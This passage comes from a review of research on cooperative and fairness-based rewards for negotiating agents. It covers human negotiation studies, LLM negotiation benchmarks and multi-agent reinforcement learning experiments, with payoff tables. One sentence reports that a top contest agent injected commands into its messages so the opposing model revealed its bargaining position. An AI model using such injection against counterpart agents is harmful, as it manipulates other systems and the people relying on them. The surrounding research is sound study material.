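Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human negotiators for decades. Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual-concern model, proposed in 1986, treats concern for one's own outcome and concern for the other side's outcome as separate quantities. A negotiator who cares a lot about both outcomes looks for a solution that suits both sides. One who cares mainly about the other side's outcome yields, one who cares mainly about their own uses pressure, and one who cares about neither does little.

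On this theory, a cooperative motive should produce better deals only in people who also hold on to their own aims. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 28 studies, against an older theory by Morton Deutsch in which the outcome depends mainly on whether negotiators are cooperative or competitive. They compared prosocial negotiators with egoistic ones and classed the studies by "resistance to yielding", meaning how firmly the negotiators stuck to what they wanted. The prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, but only when resistance to yielding was high.

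The prosocial advantage also appeared where resistance to yielding was unknown, so the results do not fit the theory neatly. They depended partly on how a study treated pairs that failed to agree. Trainers face the same choice when they decide how to score a failed negotiation.

Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers role-play an employment negotiation inside a company. They told some pairs that the company was egalitarian and others that it was hierarchical. The egalitarian pairs reached less efficient deals but came away with more "relational capital", or goodwill between the negotiators. The study tested a theory of relational accommodation, in which two people who both want to protect the relationship may settle quickly on something acceptable without pushing hard enough to discover what each of them wants most.

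The experiment changed the description of a company, not anyone's pay, so it is at best an analogy for a joint reward. The analogy is still useful because both sides gave something up and together they lost value. *Negotiators who give too much* (Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan, 2008) links economic costs in price haggling and multi-issue bargaining to "unmitigated communion", a personality trait that combines strong concern for others with little concern for oneself.

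People don't need a cooperative motive to exchange information. *Social Motives in Negotiation* used another simulated employment negotiation to compare pairs of prosocial people, pairs of self-interested people and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair reached high joint gains in the same way, by sharing more about their priorities and arguing less. Negotiators who distrust each other can still learn something from offers that cover several issues at once. If Ben turns down a package with two balls and accepts one with the book, Ana learns what he values without his telling her.

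In the dual-concern model, a negotiator can have strong concern for both sides, but λ in the additive reward sets only the ratio between the two concerns. Replacing x + y with 2x + 2y doesn't strengthen both, because group normalisation removes the factor of two. The studies of people suggest that resistance to yielding has to come from something else, which could be a penalty on any deal that leaves the negotiator below a demanding minimum. Only training experiments can show whether this works for language models.

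### Telling a concession from a trade

To separate the four routes, an evaluator can first report how often the two sides agree. For completed deals only, the evaluator can then report how much each deal was worth and how far it fell from the efficient frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient deals.

| What changed | Agreement rate | Own payoff per deal | Joint payoff per deal | Distance from the frontier |
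|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer walk-aways alone | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| A more generous division | Often rises | Falls | Same for a price; can go either way with several issues | Same if the deals were already efficient |
| More truthful exchange of priorities | Can go either way | Can go either way | Rises if the sides use the information | Falls if they use it |
| Better trades | Often rises | Usually rises | Rises | Falls |

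Averages per deal can mislead when the agreement rate changes. Suppose a tough buyer closes a sale in which the two price limits are $40 apart and loses one in which they are $5 apart. Its joint payoff averages $40 per deal. A softer buyer that closes both sales averages $22.50, although neither deal got worse. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare the same scenarios before and after training, or divide each deal's joint payoff by the highest one available in that scenario.

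Researchers often report the distance from the Nash solution, the deal with the highest Nash product, instead of the distance from the frontier. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pairs of payoffs:

√[(x − x*)² + (y − y*)²]

where x* and y* are the two sides' payoffs in the Nash solution. It depends on efficiency and also on how the sides divide the gains. In the 40-point game the Nash solution gives each side 20. An offer of 26.7 points lies about 9.4 from it and an offer of all 40 lies about 28.3 from it, but both are efficient. A negotiator that had learned only to concede could therefore move a long way from the Nash solution while staying on the frontier.

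Evaluators can also look at how the offers change during the conversation. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, use a classification that compares each offer with the same negotiator's previous one:

| Move | Negotiator's own payoff | Other side's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises |
| Nice | Same | Rises |
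| Concession | Falls | Rises |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls |
| Unfortunate | Falls | Falls |
| Silent | Same | Same |

Ana's swap is a fortunate move, and her gift of the book is a concession. Leaving the partner a hat that the negotiator doesn't want is a nice move rather than a concession.

In Keskin and colleagues' experiment, 66 people negotiated with a humanoid robot that read their facial expressions. One version of the robot used a fixed face-reading model, and the other kept adapting to the person. The adaptive version earned more for itself, and people conceded to it at a higher rate. However, the distance from the Nash solution did not change significantly, so there is no clear evidence that the deals became better for the pair.

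In *A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect*, Shearman (2004) made the same distinction by hand, videotaping negotiations with 356 participants and coding integration and accommodation as separate strategies. Evaluators of language models can also compare each concession with the model's beliefs at the time.

### Knowing the partner's priorities and giving way anyway

Cosentino and colleagues did this with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. A computer drew the buyer's and seller's values at random for each trial. Some negotiators also received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, with 100 trials in each condition. The models had no training for the task and no joint reward, so the experiment tests how prompted models behave before such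 training.

By the middle of the conversation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed models attributed to the other side were correct, but this knowledge didn't raise their payoffs. Payoffs in the next table run from 0, the worst deal a side could accept, to 1, its ideal.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
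| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer but left the seller worse off, and the sum of their payoffs rose by only 0.024. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior didn't charge more in return. The final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

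To find out what had gone wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things each time a negotiator revised its offer. One was how far the offer moved towards what the model believed the other side wanted. The other was own gain, the average movement in the negotiator's favour on the terms that mattered most to it:

own gain = (1 ÷ K) × Σ (direction the negotiator prefers × change in its offer)

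summed over its K most important terms, where the preferred direction is +1 or −1. A negotiator that logrolls should show both a move towards the partner and a positive own gain. On turns with a concession, own gain was usually close to zero or negative. It was lowest for the informed side, whether that was the buyer or the seller.

The measure gives a gain on the fifth most important term as much weight as a gain on the first, and it misses a concession whose benefit comes two messages later. But delayed benefits don't explain why the informed sellers finished with less. Another objection, this time to the benchmark, is that a negotiator that pushes its partner to the bare minimum risks a refusal, as the 40-point game shows. Even so, a careful self-interested seller has no reason to give away a preferred interior without asking for anything in return.

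Making the models plan their trades didn't help. In a second experiment, the prompt required them to name one thing to give and one thing to ask for before every offer. Among informed models, the average distance from the frontier was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, a difference well within chance, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Information had more effect than planning, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.053 among models without the plan.

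The information led to somewhat better trades, though the side that had it didn't benefit. But in the second experiment, informed models failed to reach a deal in 13% of negotiations, compared with 5% for uninformed models. If failures count as zero, the average sum is about 1.01 for informed models and 1.05 for uninformed ones. The difference in failure rates may be chance, since the rates for the same two conditions were 14% and 13% in the first experiment, but it shows how a single average can hide better trades.

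If a model already gives things away without asking for anything in return before training starts, it will produce many concessions for a joint-payoff term to reinforce.

### Warmth, trust and agreement

A more agreeable negotiator might still be worth having if it closes more deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance, each from 0 to 100.

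The rental and job negotiations covered several issues and left room for trades. The following figures are calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions for a 50-point difference in warmth.

| Outcome | All negotiations, failures included | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own points | +130 | −30 |
| Both sides' points together | +274 | +0.6, not significant |

Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more for themselves and for the pair. Among completed deals, they earned slightly less, and the pair's total was the same. Their advantage came from reaching agreement more often. Agents 50 points higher in warmth had about 1.4 times the odds of reaching a deal. The results for all negotiations alone would have made warm agents seem better at creating value.

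These results call for caution, partly because completed deals varied little in total value. They averaged roughly 4,300 points for the two sides together and typically differed from the regression's prediction by only about 87 points, so warmth had little chance to improve them. Also, the people who wrote the prompts chose how warm to make them, so any apparent effect of warmth may come from other differences between the prompts. For example, one prompt that scored zero for warmth was just an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible.

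The contest also showed that preparation can help an agent negotiate. The prompt with the best combined results told its agent to work through its own goals, the value of each item and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. That agent reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made the other model reveal its bargaining position. Neither agent needed a reward for the other side's payoff to do this well.

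Good judgement about the other side doesn't guarantee more agreements. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row, while one agent secretly tried to prevent any deal. A proposal needed four votes to pass, and every project had a deal acceptable to all four honest agents, so they could always reach agreement without the saboteur. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and these scores carried over to the next.

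The agents usually identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. But when they received scores without advice on how to use them, they never reached agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. Some honest agents voted against deals they could have accepted because they expected the saboteur to reject them, even though the deals could pass without its vote.

Clear instructions made a large difference for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast. In the setting with a single hard bargainer, it reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without trust scores, and in 68.5% with the scores and explicit advice on using them in proposals and votes. With the same advice but uninformative scores, fixed at 0.5 for everyone, it reached agreement in 49%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash judged its partners at least as accurately as Grok did but gained less.

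The value of each deal hardly changed. Sarker and colleagues report how far the honest agents' payoffs exceeded the least they would accept, counting failed negotiations as zero. For Grok, this surplus rose from 5.87 to 8.52 points when the agents wrote their own criteria for trust and had advice on using the scores. Dividing by the agreement rate gives about 12.9 points per deal before and 12.4 after, so the whole gain came from more agreements.

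## Cooperative rewards in small neural-network agents

None of those experiments trained a model on the other side's payoff. Researchers first trained models this way around 2017 and 2018, using small neural networks that began with no language and no knowledge of bargaining, so whatever they learned came from the game and the reward.

### Dividing items with and without words

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao and colleagues (2018) had two networks divide a pool of three types of item. As in Deal or No Deal, each agent knew only its own value for each type. The agents took turns proposing what they would keep until one accepted the other's proposal. The game could also end at random, and it lasted at most ten turns.

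The experiment varied the reward and the means of communication. Self-interested agents received their own payoff (λ = 0), and "prosocial" agents received the joint payoff (λ = 1). On the proposal channel, each agent saw the other's proposal, which was binding once accepted. The free-form channel carried strings of six symbols with no preset meaning and did not reveal the proposals. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending a false one carries no penalty. Some pairs had both channels and some had neither.

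Both agents learned at the same time, using REINFORCE. The table shows the joint payoff as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over 20 training runs for each combination.

| Reward | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Joint payoff | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Self-interested agents that could see binding proposals learned to trade. Each ended up with more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it, which is possible only when both keep what they value more. In one recorded game, an item type was worth 7 points apiece to the first agent and 3 to the second. The second agent cut its demand for these items from two to one, but kept asking for four items of a type worth 8 to both. It made sense for the second agent to concede the items it valued less, and neither agent was rewarded for the other's payoff.

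With a symbols-only channel, the self-interested agents did no better than with no channel. They alternated in taking the whole pool, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. The joint-payoff agents reached 0.99 with the same channel, but they had already reached 0.95 without one, so communication doesn't explain the whole difference between the two groups.

A rough calculation suggests how agents can get most of the benefit of a joint reward without communicating. If each agent's value for an item is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, giving every item to whoever values it more earns the pair an average of 6.67 points per item. If one agent takes everything, the pair averages 5, or 75% of that. If one agent keeps only the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest to its partner, the pair averages 6.25, or 94%. These percentages are close to the measured 0.77 and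 0.95, although the networks may have learned some other rule. On this reading, most of the gain from the joint reward comes from agents leaving items they value little, without knowing whether the partner wants them, and communication adds the small remainder.

### Why a joint reward removes the motive to mislead

Agent A values a single item at v, and agent B values it at w. If both have the reward x + λy, A gets a higher reward by taking the item than by leaving it to B whenever v is greater than λw, and B gets a higher reward by taking it whenever w is greater than λv.

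At λ = 0, each agent's reward is always higher if it gets the item, so A has the same reason to exaggerate as Ana had with her book, and B learns nothing from A's claims. At λ = 1, both agents' rewards are highest when the item goes to whichever agent values it more, so A lowers its own reward if its exaggeration sends the item to the agent that values it less.

When λ is between 0 and 1, the two agents sometimes disagree about who should have the item. If their values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, they disagree in a fraction 1 − λ of cases, so at λ = 0.5 they still have a reason to mislead each other half the time. Cao and colleagues tested only λ = 0 and λ = 1. They relate their result to a 1982 analysis by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which cheap talk stops being informative once the speaker's and listener's interests diverge far enough.

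To check whether the symbols meant anything, the researchers trained a classifier to recover the agents' hidden values from the messages. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For joint-payoff pairs, the classifier was right 81% of the time about the second agent's values and 26% about the first's. For self-interested pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%. In the joint-payoff pairs, the second agent described its values, and the first, which sent almost nothing informative, worked out how to divide the items.

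In one recorded game from the setting where communication worked best, the first agent used information from its partner to choose a better concession. It had planned to keep an item worth 9 points to it, but after hearing from its partner, it left the item to the partner, for whom it was worth 10. The pair's total rose by 1 point, while the first agent lost 9. At any λ below 0.9, the first agent would have earned a higher reward by keeping the item.

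A drop in score when researchers remove a channel is weak evidence of communication, because the channel's extra network capacity may itself help learning. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) give this warning in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* and distinguish messages that carry information from messages that change what the listener does. The classifier is good evidence that the messages carry information. The evidence that they change what the listener does is the recorded game and the near-perfect joint payoff, which would be hard to reach if the first agent ignored its partner's values.

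Agents trained on the joint reward didn't always use a channel well. When they could see each other's proposals, they scored slightly lower than with no channel, and adding symbols to the proposals didn't help. Cao and colleagues suspect that during training, agents settle on the meaning that proposals already have and never develop a use for the symbols. When the game always allowed the full ten turns, joint-reward agents learned to use proposals as signals and scored higher than pairs with no channel.

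Later work still linked communication to shared interests, but less strictly. The 2023 review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* treats cooperation as crucial for communication to arise, but credits competition with improving some of the resulting codes. Wei and colleagues describe a different approach from 2019, in which Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for having a causal influence on what others did, and meaningful communication followed.

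Language models change the problem more than either of these does. A self-interested model doesn't need a shared reward to learn what "I'd give up the book for a hat" means, because it has learned English before the bargaining starts. But it may still need a shared interest as an incentive to be truthful.

### A community with mixed rewards

Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members had the joint-payoff reward and the rest were self-interested. In each round of training, the agent played a randomly chosen member, and both were updated. In some versions, members had identifiers, so the agent could learn which one it was facing. In the test games, the agent played only the joint-payoff members.

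The next table gives the average own payoff of a self-interested agent that moved first, where 1 is the most it could get.

| Joint-payoff members | Name tags | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | No | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1 of 10 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 of 10 | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 of 10 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The self-interested agent took nearly everything, and name tags made this easier when that agent could see proposals. Its partners had little reason to resist. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, an agent rewarded for the joint payoff prefers any valuable deal to no deal, even one that leaves it with no items. Refusing would teach the other agent to ask for less, but the reward for a single game doesn't include that benefit.

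When the fixed agent also had the joint-payoff reward, it and its joint-payoff partners reached between 0.90 and 0.98 of the highest joint payoff. They developed informative messages in only one version, which had five joint-payoff members, symbols only and no name tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags interfered because an agent that can recognise a cooperative partner by its tag has less need to rely on its messages. Even in that version, pairs differed in how they used the symbols, although every pair included the same first agent.

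### How λ changes a prisoner's dilemma

Much of the early work on cooperative rewards used social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives undercut the common good. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest. In the version below, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Own choice and partner's choice | Own and partner's payoffs | Reward at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
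|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0, 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting when 3 + 3λ > 5, which means λ > 2/3. Against a defector, it does so when 5λ > 1 + λ, which means λ > 1/4. When λ is above 2/3, cooperating therefore earns more whatever the partner does, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma.

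Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best choice is the opposite of the partner's. Two agents at λ = 0.5 can settle into a pattern in which one always cooperates and gets 0 points while the other always defects and gets 5. Neither can raise its reward by switching alone. The total is 5, up from 2 when both defect but still short of the 6 they could have, and one of them has paid for the improvement. (In the version that Apt and Schäfer analyse, the cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on what the partner does, so the two thresholds coincide and this middle range disappears.)

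The weight changes the reward but not the payoffs. An agent at λ = 1 that meets a committed defector still gets 0 points, whereas defecting would have earned it 1.

### When cooperation is already stable

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which works only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. If both hunt, neither gains by switching to foraging, so cooperation requires no sacrifice once they reach it. Reaching it is difficult because a player who doubts that the other will hunt does better to forage.

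Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use payoffs of 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and vary the penalty for hunting alone. Suppose that a lone hunter loses 2 points. A self-interested player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 75%. With a mixed reward, the threshold becomes

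p = 3 ÷ [4(1 + λ)]

or 50% at λ = 0.5 and 37.5% at λ = 1. The threshold falls because foraging now has a cost of its own. If the partner has gone hunting, the forager leaves it to take the loss, and that loss counts in the forager's reward.

Players who start above their thresholds hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's weight widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. An agent can therefore benefit from having a cooperative reward, because accepting more risk early on draws its partner towards an outcome in which each receives 2 instead of 1.

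They then trained agents by policy gradient to see how widely the argument holds. Their prosocial reward weights both payoffs equally (λ = 1). In the two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. With five players in a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre made the whole group much more likely to hunt, but when every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a five-player game where the lowest effort by any player determined the group's result, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

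The results also depended on how often agents cooperated by chance while exploring. In one grid game, players could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it earned both players 2 points. Random play often produced the better result, and one prosocial agent was enough to help. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone and learned to stay away. A single prosocial agent helped little in this game. When the stag ran from the agents instead, they never learned to hunt it because they so rarely reached it together.

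Peysakhovich and Lerer list further drawbacks of prosocial rewards. A partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. When an agent's actions barely affect its partner's payoff, including that payoff in the reward mostly adds noise and slows learning. And if the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better with a selfish reward.

### Fairness and unequal weights

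Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward differently, by adapting Fehr and Schmidt's penalties to games where selfish behaviour benefits the individual now and hurts the group later. Chawla and colleagues later used the same penalties for negotiators. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues liken the penalty for having less reward than others to envy and the penalty for having more to guilt. The guilt penalty reduces what an agent gains by defecting to pull ahead. It also gives an early warning of harm to the group, because the gap in rewards appears long before the harm does.

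Wei and colleagues compared this approach with own-payoff and joint-payoff rewards in two such games. In Cleanup, two agents collect apples from an orchard, but apples grow back only if an agent leaves to clean a river, which earns nothing. In the harder version, cleaning attempts fail half the time. Wei and colleagues' reward uses the formula that gives extra weight to the smaller payoff, with weights of 0.3 on the agent's own payoff and 0.7 on the partner's. Without that extra weight, these values would correspond to λ = 2.33.

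| Reward in the harder Cleanup game | Combined payoff per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism plus fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint payoff | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

In every joint-payoff run, one agent cleaned while the other ate the apples. The reward was the same whichever agent got the apples, so it didn't discourage this arrangement. These pairs scored 0.06 on a scale where 0 means that one agent gets everything and 1 means equal earnings. They cleaned almost as often as the altruism-plus-fairness pairs but earned 42% less in total.

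Oddly, agents rewarded for the total earned less in total than agents rewarded for something else. Since their reward was the total itself, they must have failed to learn how to maximize it. But the comparison doesn't show that adding fairness solved the problem, because the altruism-plus-fairness agents also applied their formula to future earnings rather than to each step's reward, and Wei and colleagues chose the formula's two coefficients after a search. When they varied the coefficients separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more fairness led the agents to share the work and the apples more evenly without much changing the amount of cleaning.

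The inequity-averse agents did little better than selfish ones here, partly because the agent that didn't clean the river tended to share apples instead of helping. In Harvest, a game where agents can destroy the apple supply by picking too fast, the altruism-plus-fairness pair again earned the most, 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for joint payoff. That comparison uses a single random seed.

All of these agents had the same weights as their partners. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, McKee and colleagues instead varied social value orientation within a population. Agents trained in mixed populations tended to perform better and generalise further than agents trained in uniform ones.

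*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which using the same reward weights for every agent is provably not best. Two agents each choose a number. The team does best when the first agent's number averages ½ and the second's averages −½, so that they are 1 apart and centred on zero. Each agent's training reward also includes two guiding terms, one pulling it towards +1 and the other towards −1, and the trainer sets their weights.

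| Weights on the pulls towards +1 and −1 | Where the agents settle | Shortfall from the best team result |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents: ½ and ½ | ¼ and −¼ | 1/16 |
| First agent: ¾ and ¼; second agent: ¼ and ¾ | ½ and −½ | 0 |
| The same two sets of weights, swapped | 0 and 0 | 1/4 |

When both agents share the same weights, equal weights work best, but they pull both agents too close to zero. Giving each agent the weights that suit its part removes the shortfall. Swapping those weights between the agents keeps them just as diverse but gives a worse result than equal weights, so diversity alone doesn't help.

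These weights balance two guiding terms rather than an agent's own payoff and its partner's, so the case is not direct evidence about the best λ. But it shows that a trainer who gives a buyer and a seller the same weights for the sake of symmetry may rule out the best pair of weights.

### From fixed actions to bargaining

The stag hunt argument applies to bargaining only if the partner can learn. A frozen partner never becomes more willing to cooperate during training, however many risks the negotiator takes. It can still respond to a generous offer within one conversation, but then the negotiator is exploiting a habit the partner already has.

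Being frank about one's priorities can resemble cooperating in a stag hunt or in a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles a stag hunt if a good trade needs both sides' information and a bluff would spoil it. Adding a joint-payoff term to the reward may then help two learners reach that trade. The situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if a negotiator does best by misleading a frank partner, and the term can then leave the frank side worse off.

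Cooperation in the social dilemmas is also easier to find than a good trade in a negotiation. "Cooperate" and "hunt" are already on the list of actions, and two players choosing at random in a two-action game will both pick the cooperative one a quarter of the time. The reward only has to make that choice more attractive. In Cleanup the agents had to learn a longer routine, but the cleaning action was available from the start, and its effect didn't depend on anyone's private values. A negotiator has no ready-made action for proposing a trade that suits both sides. It first has to find out which trade that is, and a higher λ doesn't provide that information.

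## Fairness rewards, failed negotiations and the choice of training partner

A negotiator first trained on human dialogues can already phrase a trade proposal when reinforcement learning begins. How it learns to use such proposals depends on how its training partner responds. Chawla and colleagues examined the method Lewis and colleagues used for Deal or No Deal, in which the partner is a frozen model trained to imitate people, and found that this partner agrees far too readily.

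### A partner that accepts almost anything

About 80% of the human dialogues in the dataset end in a deal, so a network that imitates them learns to agree whatever the terms. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, the two sides divide two books, one hat and three balls. The learner values each book at 1 point, and the hat and each ball at 2. Its partner values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The learner asks for the hat and all the balls, and the partner accepts, which gives the learner 8 points and the partner 0.

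The learner could have scored the same 8 points by taking the two books instead of the hat, which would have given its partner 7. But a self-interested learner has no reason to prefer that deal when its partner will accept getting no points.

Chawla and colleagues point out that the agent Lewis and colleagues trained this way did well against its imitation partner but much worse against people, who often preferred no deal to a deal with an uncompromising partner. Two copies of such an agent do no better with each other. In a published example with one book, two hats and two balls, both keep demanding the book and something else until they run out of turns, and both score zero.

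### Six agents, two rewards and three partners

A trainer can respond by changing the reward or the partner. Chawla and colleagues tried both in a 2 × 3 design. They first trained an imitation model on the human dialogues, then trained two agents against a frozen copy of it. The "selfish" agent was rewarded for its own payoff, while the "fair" agent received the fairness reward, which subtracts three quarters of the gap between the two payoffs from the agent's own. These two agents were then frozen and used as partners to train four new agents, which completed the six combinations of reward and partner.

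All six agents used the same small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each trained with REINFORCE on nearly 16,000 dialogues. A conversation that reached 20 utterances counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero. A stubborn partner affects training through this limit, because a learner that also refuses to give way gets nothing. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner had the same reward as the standard agent and differed only in its training experience.

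People recruited online then held 583 conversations with the agents, between 90 and 103 per agent, and nobody took part twice. In nearly 30% of cases, the person and the agent entered different deals at the end, usually because one of them had made a mistake. The researchers read these conversations and corrected the entries by hand, discarding the few that remained unclear. The corrected scores measure bargaining better, but they are somewhat generous, since the original rules give both players zero when their entries conflict.

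The table gives the average points from these conversations, first with failures counted as zero and then for completed deals alone.

| Reward | Training partner | Walk-aways | Agent's and person's points | Joint points | Agent's and person's points per deal | Joint points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.2% | 5.99, 5.72 | 11.71 | 6.32, 6.03 | 12.35 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.0% | 6.04, 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.43, 6.24 | 12.67 |
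| Fair | Selfish | 5.2% | 5.80, 5.59 | 11.39 | 6.12, 5.89 | 12.01 |
| Selfish | Imitation | 19.8% | 5.58, 4.70 | 10.28 | 6.96, 5.86 | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair | 24.4% | 5.20, 4.59 | 9.79 | 6.88, 6.07 | 12.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 9.7% | 5.90, 6.18 | 12.09 | 6.54, 6.85 | 13.39 |

When failed negotiations are counted, the fair agents averaged 11.67 joint points and the selfish ones 10.72, a statistically significant difference. The agents' own points did not differ significantly, so the people they negotiated with received most of the benefit.

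The selfish agents did better in the deals they completed. All three reached deals worth more in total than any of the fair agents did, about 13.1 points on average against 12.3. They also earned more for themselves per deal, 6.79 points against 6.28. The fair agents led overall only because they closed about 95% of their negotiations, while the selfish agents closed about 82%.

### Why the fair agents' deals were worth less

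Conversations with fair agents averaged between four and five utterances, and those with selfish agents between six and nine. Some of the printed examples suggest that the fair agents settled before finding a better deal. In one, the person proposed taking a hat worth 8 points to them and two books worth nothing to them, and the agent agreed at once, getting 4 points. The two books were together worth another 4 points to the agent, so asking for them would have produced an 8–8 deal without lowering the person's score. The agent had an incentive to ask, because the fairness reward for that deal is 8, compared with 1 for the deal it accepted.

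In another example, the reward itself is part of the trouble. A fair agent kept two hats that it didn't value and the person did, and the deal ended 7–5 in the agent's favour. Handing over both hats would have made it 7–9. The fairness reward is 5.5 in either case, because the gap is 2 points whichever side is ahead. (Handing over one hat, for 7–7, would have scored 7.)

A selfish agent can lose much more by insisting on its demands. One that had trained against a fair partner asked for a book worth 8 points to it and a hat worth 2. The person offered the book and asked for everything else. The agent kept asking for both items until the person left, so it lost the 8 points it would have got by accepting the offer.

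### How far the comparison can be trusted

Completed deals are a selected sample, so the selfish agents' deals might look better only because people walked away in scenarios with little room for trades. Suppose both kinds of agent would reach equally valuable deals in the same scenarios, and the fair agents' average is lower only because they closed more negotiations. By a rough calculation, those extra deals, about one negotiation in eight, would have to average only 7.7 joint points, whereas giving the whole pool to one player yields 10. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap only if the deals the selfish agents lost were unusually poor.

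The selfish and fair groups differ by 0.7 points per deal, which is about 2.5 standard errors, calculated from the published standard errors. That is more than chance usually produces, but the true difference could be only a few tenths of a point. Comparisons between single agents are even less certain. The selfish agent with the selfish partner had the highest joint points overall, 12.09, but its lead of 0.18 over the best fair agent is far smaller than the standard error of either score.

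Its improvement over the standard selfish agent, from 10.28 to 12.09, is better supported. The lower walk-away rate alone would have produced about 70% of that rise. The rest reflects a change in payoffs per completed deal, with the agent's own falling from 6.96 to 6.54 and the person's rising from 5.86 to 6.85. Of these two changes, only the person's gain is clearly distinguishable from noise. On these averages, the agent seems mainly to have learned to give more away, which slightly raised its own overall score because more people agreed to deal with it.

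Chawla and colleagues read the result more favourably, as evidence that the agent also learned to find creative solutions. Their main example has one book, three hats and one ball. The book is worth 10 points to the person and 2 to the agent, which values the ball at 5 and each hat at 1. The person offered the agent the ball and suggested splitting the books. The agent instead proposed to keep the ball and two hats and leave the book to the person, which gave the agent 7 points and the person 10. This is a good trade, though the fairness reward would rank it below an even 5–5 split. But the agent could have scored 8 without lowering the person's score by also keeping the third hat, which the person didn't value.

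The experiment doesn't test a joint-payoff reward. The fair agents' deals were worth less, possibly because of the fairness formula, and this difference might not appear at λ = 1. The experiment does show that a negotiator can learn to avoid many failed negotiations without any reward for its partner's payoff, if failures are common enough in training.

### Agents against agents, and what people thought of them

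Chawla and colleagues also had the trained agents play one another, with 388 conversations per pairing. The selfish agents that had trained against the imitation model or the fair agent scored well by taking advantage of fair agents. When they played each other, they deadlocked and both sides scored extremely low. The selfish agent that had trained against a selfish partner generally scored well, and so did its partners. One of its opponents was the agent it had trained against, so familiarity may explain part of its success.

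The same tournament shows that results against a single opponent can be misleading. The standard selfish agent looked like a strong negotiator against the imitation model, mainly because the imitation model rarely let a negotiation fail.

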